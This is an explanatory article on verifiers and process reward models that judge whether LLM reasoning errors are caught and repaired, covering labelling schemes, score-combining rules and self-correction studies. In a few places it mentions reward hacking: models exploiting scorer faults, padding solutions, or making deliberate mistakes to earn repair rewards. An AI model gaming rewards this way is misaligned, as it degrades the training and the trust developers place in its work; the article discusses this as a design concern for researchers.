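# Recovery-aware verifiers: checking whether reasoning errors are caught and repaired

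## What a recovery-aware verifier checks

In language model research, a verifier is a program that scores a model's written reasoning. Most verifiers reward either a correct final answer or steps that contain no mistakes. A recovery-aware verifier also distinguishes mistakes that the reasoning later repairs from those it leaves uncorrected. This distinction began to matter when developers trained models to write at length before answering, because such models often make a mistake midway and then fix it themselves.

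Take a small problem. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? A model writes six steps:

- s1: There are 33 multiples of 3.
- s2: There are 20 multiples of 5.
- s3: So there are 53 in all.
- s4: 53 is about half of 100, which seems plausible.
- s5: Wait, multiples of 15 were counted twice. There are 6 of them, so 53 − 6 = 47.
- s6: The answer is 47.

The solution reaches the right answer. Step s3 is wrong because the multiples of 15 (15, 30, 45 and so on) appear in both counts, but s5 corrects the error. A grader who checks only the answer gives full marks, while one who reads from the top and stops at the first mistake fails the solution at s3. Both verdicts are defensible, and much of the literature on verifiers concerns which one a given scorer actually gives.

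### Traces and steps

A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes between a question and its answer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) distinguish short chains from long ones. A model that writes short chains doesn't review its earlier steps, so the steps after an error are probably wrong too. Models that write long chains break the problem into parts, try several approaches and correct themselves. Yang and colleagues trace long chains to OpenAI's 2024 o1 model, which learned to write them through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the model's own attempts.

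A thinking trace is the long working text that a reasoning model of this kind produces before its final response, and the two can differ a lot. The final response to the divisibility problem might contain only 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, so a verifier that reads just that response would not see s3. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) makes this point about existing step scorers, which were trained mainly on final responses.

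*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, finds that "wait" and "alternatively" frequently mark the places where the model reconsiders. By themselves, though, such words are weak evidence that an error was repaired. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) sorts the sentences of traces by function, and its guidelines for the "Verify" category list "This result seems reasonable because..." as a typical opening. Step s4 fits that description, but it checks a wrong number and finds no error. Here, "reflection" means any passage in which a model re-examines its earlier work, and "repair" means a step that corrects or replaces an earlier error so that the reasoning no longer depends on it. Steps s4 and s5 are both reflection, but only s5 is a repair.

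How to divide a trace into steps is partly a matter of choice. Many researchers split the text at blank lines. Yang and colleagues found that this cuts ideas in half and produces too many pieces, so they fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 re-divided solutions to write in coherent steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes other choices, from scoring every token (the word fragments a model writes in) to merging neighbouring steps. The choice affects how recovery is divided between steps. If s5 is split into its sentences, the first contains the detection but no repair, and the trace's total remains 53 until the subtraction.

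### Outcome and process reward models

The usual technical name for a verifier is a reward model. Write p for the problem and τ for the whole trace, with steps τ_1 to τ_n. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the complete trace:

r = R(p, τ)

A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step, in the light of the steps before it:

r_i = R(p, τ_1 … τ_(i−1), τ_i)

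An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it needs no learned model if a reference answer exists. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule-based grader that extracts the boxed final answer and checks whether it equals the reference. An outcome reward model (ORM) is useful when there is no reference, because it estimates correctness from the text.

The comparison between the two kinds of supervision goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Working at DeepMind with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they measured two things. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of answers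 wrong, almost the same as the 22.3% of a model that learned to imitate human solutions. Its trace error was 19.8%, against 11.4%. (Human raters disagreed often enough that the ranges around those last two figures overlap.)

In one of their examples of a trace error, a model is asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2, which gives the correct answer of 12.

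In 2023 a team at OpenAI ran the comparison on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, and found that process supervision worked clearly better. The process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset. The team also released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human judgements on individual steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the gap between the methods was wider on MATH because GSM8K problems take fewer steps, so a step scorer has less to catch.

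Under the 2022 definition, a trace error is a right answer reached with at least one wrong step, so both the divisibility trace and the face mask trace qualify. But the model that counted multiples went back and fixed its mistake, while the final answer of 12 in the face mask trace still depends on the false sentence about days. Grouping the two together mattered little when models seldom corrected themselves, but it matters more now.

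### Two sources of step labels

Developers train a PRM on solutions whose steps are already labelled. The older source of these labels is human annotators who mark the first error. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. They labelled every step before it "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. In a common variant, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the PRM800K line of work, developers drop the steps after the first error in a wrong solution.

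On the divisibility trace, the 2022 rule marks s1 and s2 correct and s3 to s6 incorrect, even though s6 states the right answer. This is consistent with the rule, because each label records whether *all* the steps so far are correct, and s3 is not. Still, it is odd that the definition of a major mistake mentions undoing a step when the labels cannot show that a later step has done so.

The cheaper source is Monte Carlo labelling, which Wang and colleagues used to build training data without human annotators. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a second model, the completer, continues the solution several times from that step (eight times in their experiments), and a program compares each resulting answer with the reference. The soft estimate is a simple fraction:

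soft label = correct continuations ÷ all continuations

The hard estimate is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for roughly 440,000 solutions. Sampling from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces it with a binary search. If no continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there.

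Suppose that five of eight continuations from s3 correct the double counting and end at 47. The soft label is then 0.625 and the hard label is 1, so a false step enters the training data as a good one. If the completer never corrects the error, the same step gets 0. Liu and colleagues distinguish a step's "value", an estimate of where it is likely to lead, from its "correctness", whether it is true. Step s3 can have a high value even though it is false. Neither kind of label, as these early methods produced them, records that s5 repaired the error.

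### Three uses for the scores

The simplest use of a verifier is Best-of-N, where a model writes N answers to the same question and the verifier selects the one it scores highest. Wang and colleagues reached 47.0% accuracy this way on a 500-problem subset of MATH, with 256 candidates per problem from DeepSeek-67B. Taking the most common answer gave 45.4%, and selecting with an outcome reward model (ORM) gave 45.3%.

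A PRM scores each step, so Best-of-N needs a rule for combining the scores into one. Wang and colleagues take the lowest score, and Yang and colleagues take the last. The choice matters for traces that contain repairs. Suppose a verifier scores s1 to s6 as 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The lowest score is 0.1. A rival trace that stops after s3 and answers 53 has the same lowest score, so the two tie despite the repair. The last score separates them easily, provided that the verifier has learned to let its scores rise again after a mistake. A verifier that has learned first-error labels well will keep its scores low from the mistake to the end of the trace.

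In step-by-step search, the model proposes several candidates for the next step, the verifier keeps the best, and the model continues from there. If the verifier picks a candidate at s3 that subtracts the 6, no recovery is needed. If it keeps the bad step instead, it must then choose between candidates like s4, which accept 53, and candidates like s5, which reject it. A scorer that treats everything after an error as equally wrong can't choose between them. Step-by-step search doesn't always help. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that selecting after each step gave a final-answer error 1 to 2% higher than selecting among whole solutions.

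Reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards to train the model. Wang and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B at the end of each step and raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using rewards from an ORM. A scorer's faults matter more here than in selection, because a model under training can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) raises this concern about PRMs in particular.

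Much recent work uses a training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one question. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model answers the divisibility problem four times, ending twice at 47 and twice at 53, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

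With an outcome-only reward, that +1 applies to every step of the six-step trace, so the blunder in s3 is reinforced as much as the repair in s5. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can also use step scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a step's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. This is finer-grained, but a large reward for s5 also raises the advantage of s3, the mistake that s5 repairs.

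### Four properties of a trace

"Correct" can mean at least four things when people apply it to a trace. The final answer may be correct. Every step may be valid. The surviving argument may be valid, meaning the reasoning that the answer still depends on once the model has withdrawn or replaced earlier steps. And the model may actually have detected and repaired an error. The six-step trace has a correct answer, a valid surviving argument and a real repair. It lacks only the property that every step is valid. Small changes to it pull the four apart:

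| Trace | Final answer correct | Every step valid | Surviving argument valid | Error detected and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s6 as written | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 at the first attempt | yes | yes | yes | no, there was none |
| s1 to s4, then "the answer is 53" | no | no | no | no |
| s1 to s4, then "the answer is 47" with no reason | yes | no | no | no |
| s5 finds the double counting but puts the multiples of 15 at 7, answer 46 | no | no | no | detected, badly repaired |
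| s1 to s4, then a fresh count in blocks of 15 that gives 47 | yes | no | yes | replaced, never detected |

The last row is the hard case. The model drops 53 and reaches 47 by sound reasoning, but never identifies why 53 was wrong. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it deserves credit for catching an error, and the verifier's designer has to decide.

Existing tests mostly measure whether every step is valid. ProcessBench, a benchmark that *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses, requires a verifier to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. The right output is s3 for both the six-step trace and the trace that ends at 53, so a verifier that cannot detect repairs at all could still get a perfect score.

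Prompts for judge models differ in what they count as a correct step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the judge sees what comes after a step and must mark the step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. This separates the validity of s3 from the success of the trace, as a recovery-aware scorer must. The prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps. Read literally, this would make s5 incorrect because it contradicts s3, even though it does so to correct s3.

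An unresolved error is a mistake on which the current line of reasoning still depends. The six-step trace contains one after s4 but not after s5, so a verifier should give it a low score when reading only as far as s4 and a higher score two steps later. At a minimum, a recovery-aware verifier has to rank this trace above the one that ends at 53, and do so because of s5, without needing the reference answer, 47. How to rank it against the clean solution in the second row is less obvious. The two are equally good for choosing an answer, but in training, rewarding the repaired version more gives the model a reason to make the mistake on purpose.

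## Testing whether an existing verifier misjudges corrected reasoning

Before building a new verifier, a developer can check whether an existing one penalises repairs. The test compares two sets of solutions that all reach the correct answer:

1. Sample solutions from a model that writes long thinking traces, and keep those whose final answer matches the reference.
2. Read the steps, or have a strong judge model read them, and sort the solutions. In the first set every step is valid. In the second, each solution has at least one wrong step that the model later repairs. Solutions that reach the right answer with the error still in place, like the face mask example, go in neither set.
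3. Score both sets with the verifier, using one fixed rule and threshold to turn each solution's step scores into "accept" or "reject".
4. Compare the two acceptance rates.

A verifier that credits repairs should accept both sets at about the same rate. Yang and colleagues, who call the sets "error-free" and "reflection-based", ran this test on three open PRMs of about seven billion parameters each.

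| Verifier | Error-free set | Reflection-based set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

All three verifiers accepted fewer of the repaired solutions than of the flawless ones. MathShepherd-PRM-7B, which was trained on Wang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels, rejected almost three quarters of the repaired solutions. It also rejected a fifth of the flawless ones, so it rejects too many sound solutions in general, and repaired ones especially.

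An annotated trace in the appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper shows what a repaired solution can look like. The problem asks which of five runners has the second-highest average speed. In step 5 of 11, the model sets out to divide 4 by 2.5 to get Briana's speed but writes 0.625, which is 2.5 divided by 4. It therefore ranks Carla second in steps 6 and 7. In step 8 it rechecks all the divisions, repeats the same error and confirms the result with a "yes". In step 9 it corrects Briana's speed to 1.6, which puts her second, and the last two steps keep that answer. Four of the eleven steps are wrong, including the failed check in step 8.

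### What the acceptance rates can hide

Yang and colleagues do not report how many solutions each set contained, what threshold they used, or how they turned step scores into a verdict on a whole solution. The missing verdict rule matters most. If a solution passes only when every step scores above 0.5, a verifier that correctly gives s3 a low score rejects the six-step divisibility trace. A verifier that scored every step correctly would reject the entire reflection-based set, because each solution in it contains an error. Under that rule, a verifier can accept a repaired solution only by missing the errors in it. If the verdict depends on the last step's score, a high acceptance rate is more encouraging, because it could mean that the scores recovered after the repair.

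So the 0.88 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is hard to interpret. Another result from the same work suggests that it partly reflects leniency. On 800 long solutions with a label for every step, this verifier accepted 97.2% of the correct steps, but 36.6% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B and MathShepherd-PRM-7B were too strict, accepting only 35.1% and 37.6% of the correct steps, though most of the steps they accepted were correct. The Qwen verifier may have the smallest gap between the two sets because it often misses the error.

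The step scores resolve the ambiguity. On the divisibility trace, the score should fall at s3, stay low at s4 and rise at s5. If it never falls, the verifier missed the error. If it falls and stays low, the verifier caught the error but gave no credit for the repair. It also helps to add a third set of solutions whose errors remain unresolved, some with wrong answers and some with answers that are right by luck, because a verifier that accepts everything would do very well on the first two sets but very badly on this one.

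Difficulty is another possible explanation for the gap. Models make and repair more mistakes on hard problems, so the reflection-based set probably contains longer solutions to harder questions. In Yang and colleagues' data, solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K averaged 6.9 steps and 2.5 reflection words such as "rethink". Solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, averaged 25.8 steps and 12.0 reflection words. A verifier that scores long solutions lower would therefore also show a gap. The cleanest control is to pair each repaired solution with an error-free solution of similar length to the same problem. I would be surprised if length explained all of a 52-point gap, but it could explain much of a 10-point one.

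With 30 solutions in each set, a fall from 0.98 to 0.88 could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each, the true gap would plausibly be between roughly 3 and 17 percentage points.

### Why repaired solutions score badly

Yang and colleagues argue that one cause is the training data, because the conventional recipe drops the steps after the first error in a wrong solution. The scorer is therefore trained on valid steps and errors that follow valid steps, but on almost no valid steps that follow an error, as s5 does. MathShepherd-PRM-7B differs slightly because Monte Carlo labelling covers every step. But if the completer seldom corrects mistakes, the training has much the same effect on the scorer.

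The recipe rests on an assumption that Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state formally. They label prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given step, instead of single steps. Let y(τ_:t) be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

y(τ_:t+1) ≥ y(τ_:t)

A prefix that contains an error still contains it after the model adds another step, so the label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. This matches the 2022 labelling rule, under which every step from s3 on in the six-step trace counts as wrong. The whole solution takes the highest label of any prefix, so a single error makes it count as wrong.

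This works as intended for solutions without repairs. In one example from Jia and colleagues, a model looks for distinct positive integers with a product of 84 and the smallest possible sum. Its third step proposes 7, 2, 2 and 3, which uses 2 twice. The verifier's estimated probability of an error is 0.18 after the first step and 0.03 after the second, then jumps to 0.84 after the third and ends at 0.94. The estimate should stay high because the final step depends on the repeated 2.

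The assumption causes a different problem when training labels come from final answers, as they do in the main experiments of Jia and colleagues. The six-step trace ends at 47, so its overall label is "no error". If the overall label is the highest of the prefix labels, every prefix must be free of errors, including the one that ends at s3. The scorer is therefore trained to treat 33 + 20 = 53 as error-free. Jia and colleagues recognise this as label noise and tested a mild version of it by replacing up to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones while keeping the label "correct". The average score for locating first errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for ordinary solutions, but well over 20% of long traces with correct answers could contain a repaired mistake.

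Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also treat errors as permanent, but they define them by their consequences. A solution enters a "wrong state" at the first step after which it can no longer reach the correct answer. Let h(t) be the probability that step t enters the wrong state, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is

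S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

By this definition, the six-step trace never enters a wrong state, because it reaches 47. A trace that shares s1 to s3 but ends at 53 goes wrong at s3. However, a scorer given only the steps up to s3 has the same text in both cases. If half of such traces recover, its best estimate of h(3) is 0.5. S then stays at or below 0.5 for the rest of the solution, even if s5 fully repairs the error, because no later factor can exceed 1.

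### The rule that combines step scores

A verifier can score every step sensibly and still choose the wrong solution in Best-of-N if it combines the scores badly. According to Jia and colleagues, developers typically take the minimum of the step scores, or their product when the scores are probabilities.

Suppose a verifier gives the six steps of the divisibility trace scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95. A good recovery-aware verifier might produce these illustrative scores, which are low for the error and the failed check and high for the repair. A rival trace has four steps and ends at 53. It words the addition more smoothly, so the verifier penalizes it less and gives the steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.60.

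| Rule | Repaired trace (47) | Rival trace (53) | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 | 53 |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.22 | 53 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.73 | 53 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 47 |

Three of the four rules select the wrong answer. Worse, the minimum rule penalizes the repaired trace because the verifier correctly gave s3 a low score. If the verifier had missed the error and scored both s3 and s4 at 0.9, the repaired trace would have been selected.

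Scoring a solution by its lowest step score works well when every error is fatal, because sound steps elsewhere cannot offset a bad one. But this score doesn't reflect whether the answer still depends on the bad step. It is also fragile on long traces, where one misjudged step is enough to give a good solution a low score.

Multiplying the step scores also fails to credit repairs, and it penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a flawless 7-step solution gets 0.70 and a flawless 26-step solution gets 0.26. Yang and colleagues found average lengths of about 7 steps for GSM8K and 26 for AIME, so the penalty is large at realistic lengths.

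Using the mean step score reduces the penalty for an unresolved error as well as for a repaired one. If the rival trace added ten true but pointless steps scored at 0.95 each, its mean would rise from 0.73 to 0.89 while its answer stayed wrong. Training on this score would therefore reward a model for padding its solutions.

The last score gets this example right if the verifier has tracked which errors the answer still depends on. If it hasn't, the last score may be little more than a guess about whether the final answer is correct. Jia and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a scorer on whole-solution labels using a strict maximum over the prefixes. On wrong solutions, its estimated probability of error stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply. The scorer had become an outcome reward model, and such a scorer would probably accept the face mask solution,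 because its answer of 12 is correct.

Switching to the last score does not fix an existing PRM either. Yang and colleagues, who use this rule, gave the three verifiers ten solutions to each 2024 AIME problem. A small reasoning model wrote the solutions, which were chosen so that at most two of each ten were correct. The verifiers picked a correct solution for 27% to 37% of the problems, depending on the verifier and on how the researchers divided the text into steps. Picking at random would succeed at most 20% of the time.

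### Finding errors in long traces

A verifier can properly credit a repair only if it can detect the original error. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested this ability with DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

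Automatic checks first selected traces likely to contain errors. GPT-4 then grouped the steps of each trace into sections, one per sub-task, with an average of about 16 per trace. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, whether it was useful, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained a reflection and, if so, whether the reflection was correct. For each error, they also noted where it began, explained it and wrote a correction. In one trace, the problem was to find the probability that lengths 1, x and y can form a triangle, with x and y drawn at random between 0 and 3. The annotator marked the step containing the claim that x + y > 1 always holds, which is false if both are 0.3.

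DeltaBench is more informative about repairs than ProcessBench because it requires a verifier to find all the faulty sections, not only the first faulty step. If each step of the divisibility trace is a section, and s4 counts as wrong because it accepts 53, then a scorer that rejects everything from the first error onward flags s3 to s6. It finds both faulty sections, but its flags on s5 and s6 are false alarms, which lower its score.

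He et al. measured performance with F1, which combines the share of faulty sections a verifier finds (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision). They computed F1 for each trace and averaged the results. For PRMs, they flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset.

| Verifier | Type | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | prompted critic | 40.8 |
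| GPT-4o-mini | prompted critic | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted critic | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | prompted critic | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 26.4 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | PRM | 2.2 |

A prompted critic is a general language model that is given the whole trace and told to list the faulty sections. The best one found 57% of the faulty sections on average, but only 37% of its flags were right. Neither a larger PRM nor a critic trained for reasoning did better. DeepSeek-R1 was worse at criticising its own traces than those of other models, with an F1 of about 0.21 against 0.33. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are best read as a baseline for newer verifiers.

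The near-zero score for the Skywork PRM partly reflects the threshold. When He and colleagues instead picked the lowest-scoring section of each trace, that section was faulty 31.6% of the time for the Skywork model and 49.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork model could often rank sections within a trace, even though a single threshold for all traces failed. Anyone running the acceptance test should also check rankings within each trace, since a badly placed threshold can look like an inability to recognise repairs.

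The annotations also show that 67.8% of the traces contained no effective reflection, which He and colleagues define as one that leads to the right answer. (Their introduction gives 67.8% as the share of reflections that were useless, but their chart counts traces.) The figure was 62.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces were chosen for their likely errors, so ordinary traces would probably contain effective reflection more often. Still, a verifier that raised its score at every "wait" would often reward reflection that didn't help.

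### When strict scoring is right

The reader of a finished proof or a model's final response wants an argument that holds from start to finish. A mathematician should expect a referee to send back a proof that states a false lemma on page 2 and retracts it on page 5. The monotone assumption is a reasonable standard for such texts, and a verifier that accepts errors because they are later corrected would be worse.

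Strict scoring also works well in selection when models seldom repair their mistakes. Jia and colleagues had ordinary instruction-following models generate 64 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, then multiplied their verifier's step scores to choose among them. With Mistral-7B, this method reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 22.8% for taking the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, the gain was much smaller, 71.4% against 70.6%.

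A score that can never recover after an error also does not necessarily discourage reflection in training. When Zhang and colleagues used theirs as a reward, the model wrote phrases such as "let's check" more often as training went on, and its accuracy on MATH problems rose. Counting phrases does not show that the model repaired more errors, but the result is evidence against the simplest worry, that permanent penalties would train models to stop checking their work.

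The disagreement is about which text the strict standard should apply to. Jia and colleagues limit their main argument to reasoning without self-correction, but an appendix sketches an extension to traces with repairs. They represent the reasoning as a graph in which nodes are claims and arrows show what each claim follows from. When the model retracts a claim, its node is removed, and the verifier scores only the argument that remains. In the divisibility problem, the graph contains the false total of 53 after s3. At s5, 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 replaces it. The estimated probability of error should then fall, which identifies s5 as a repair, and the final graph can pass the strictest check.

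Jia and colleagues presented this as a concept and did not test it. The graph is difficult to build because it requires deciding which claims the model has withdrawn. This is easy in s5, where the model says what it counted twice. In the variant where the model drops 53 without comment and counts again in blocks of 15, the verifier has to notice that nothing later uses the old total and infer that the model withdrew it.

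## Measuring whether outcome-only training already teaches recovery

A developer who finds that a verifier penalises repairs still has to decide how much the model needs to learn about repairing its mistakes. Training on final answers alone may already produce a model that catches most of them. If so, a recovery-aware verifier is useful mainly for choosing among finished solutions, and there is little reason to reward repairs during training, since the model could learn to game that reward.

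### Recovery and spoiling rates

The simplest test compares the first answer the model proposes in a trace with its final answer. For example, if 70 of 100 traces start with a right answer and 30 with a wrong one, the model might correct 6 of the 30 wrong answers by the end and replace 2 of the 70 right ones with wrong ones.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
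| First answer right | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| First answer wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. The recovery rate is the share of wrong starts that end right, which is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. The spoiling rate is the share of right starts that end wrong, 2 ÷ 70, or 2.9%. If a is the accuracy of the first answer, r the recovery rate and s the spoiling rate, then

final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

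This is why a change in accuracy is a poor measure of recovery. Suppose another model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates as the first, but starts right 95% of the time. It has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair, so its accuracy falls to 93.3%.

With only 30 wrong starts, a measured recovery rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 37%. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 wrong starts, which for this model means more than 800 traces.

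The six-step divisibility trace counts as a recovery because its first total is 53 and its final answer is 47. The variant that jumps from 53 to 47 without explanation also counts, so someone has to read a sample of the recoveries to see how many contain a repair. The measure also misses any error the model fixes before it proposes an answer. If s1 had counted 34 multiples of 3 and s2 had corrected this to 33, the first candidate answer would be unaffected.

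To show that training *taught* recovery, a developer has to measure the model before and after training. Comparing recovery rates can be misleading, because training changes which problems the model gets wrong. If it removes the mistakes that are easiest to repair, the recovery rate can fall even though the model has become better at repairing mistakes.

### Inserted errors

Experimenters avoid this problem by inserting the same errors into the reasoning of both versions of the model. They write out some correct steps, change one of them, and let the model continue. In the divisibility problem, they might change the number of multiples of 5 to 25.

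The test also needs a control in which the steps are sound, because a model that writes "wait" after every step would otherwise seem to notice everything. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, build this control into their test. They record whether the model writes a word such as "wait" or "actually" within two sentences. The hit rate H is how often it does so after a faulty step, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it does so after sound ones. Two standard formulas from signal detection theory combine the rates:

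d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A higher d′ means the word separates errors from sound steps better. A lower c means the model writes the word more readily in both cases.

In an invented example, H is 60% and F is 20% before training, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. After training, H is 90% and F is 40%, so d′ rises to 1.53 and c falls to −0.51. The model has become better at noticing errors but more likely to raise false alarms. Kou and colleagues found a change in the same direction when they compared OLMo-3, a fully open model, before and after reinforcement learning. This is some of the most direct evidence that such training can improve error detection. It does not show that the model then fixed the errors, because a model can write "wait" without correcting anything.

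### The case that final-answer rewards are enough

The best-known evidence comes from R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its developers started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Its use of "wait" rose suddenly during training, which the developers called an "aha moment". Since the training didn't reward reflection directly, the growth in reflection suggests that it helped the model reach correct answers.

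The developers' own example is less persuasive because it shows the model reflecting but doesn't show it repairing an error. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The algebra printed before this point is correct, and the model's re-evaluation begins by squaring both sides again.

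A more indirect argument is that an obvious alternative, teaching self-correction by imitation alone, failed. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced each of one to four correct steps with an artificial error, the sentence "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE", and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction but not the error.

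The models learned to handle artificial errors well. Wu and colleagues then tested them on realistic errors, taken from a counterpart model trained only on clean solutions. They cut off that model's solution just after its first mistake and had the error-trained model continue. Recognition fell sharply in most cases, from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. Qwen2.5 still recognised 78% of the realistic errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original error.

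Unfamiliar kinds of error do not explain this. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 real mistakes in multiplication, the draws included an exact copy of the real mistake at least 95% of the time. The difference seems to lie in the context in which a model makes a given mistake. They argue that this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own errors, succeeds. The argument is plausible, but the experiments showed only that one substitute for reinforcement learning fails. They included no model trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well it works.

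In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on tiny models they had trained from scratch to play number games and Sudoku. Some models had learned from full search records, including wrong turns and returns to earlier positions, while others had seen only the correct path. Training with GRPO consistently improved the models that could already backtrack, and they discovered new search strategies. Models that had seen only correct paths became more accurate at the first attempt but gained less from sampling many attempts. This supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking in a model that has already learned it.

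### What models learn before reinforcement learning

That narrower claim matters because R1-Zero may have inherited some of its tendency to reflect from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model 500 MATH questions and found that it already reflected on its work. On a question about Pascal's triangle, for example, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training increased a tendency that the base model already had.

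Reflection also wasn't reliably associated with better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question removes the main effect of difficulty, but the model may still reflect more when an attempt is already going badly. In that case, reflection could be helping and still look useless.

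Longer traces are weak evidence as well. In a common form of GRPO, the training objective divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.001 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.00025 for one of 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and Liu and colleagues argue that this may account for some of the growth in length that others had attributed to better reasoning.

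Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens in 17 of them. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens, though its low starting score partly reflects an unsuitable prompt format. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces started using the word.

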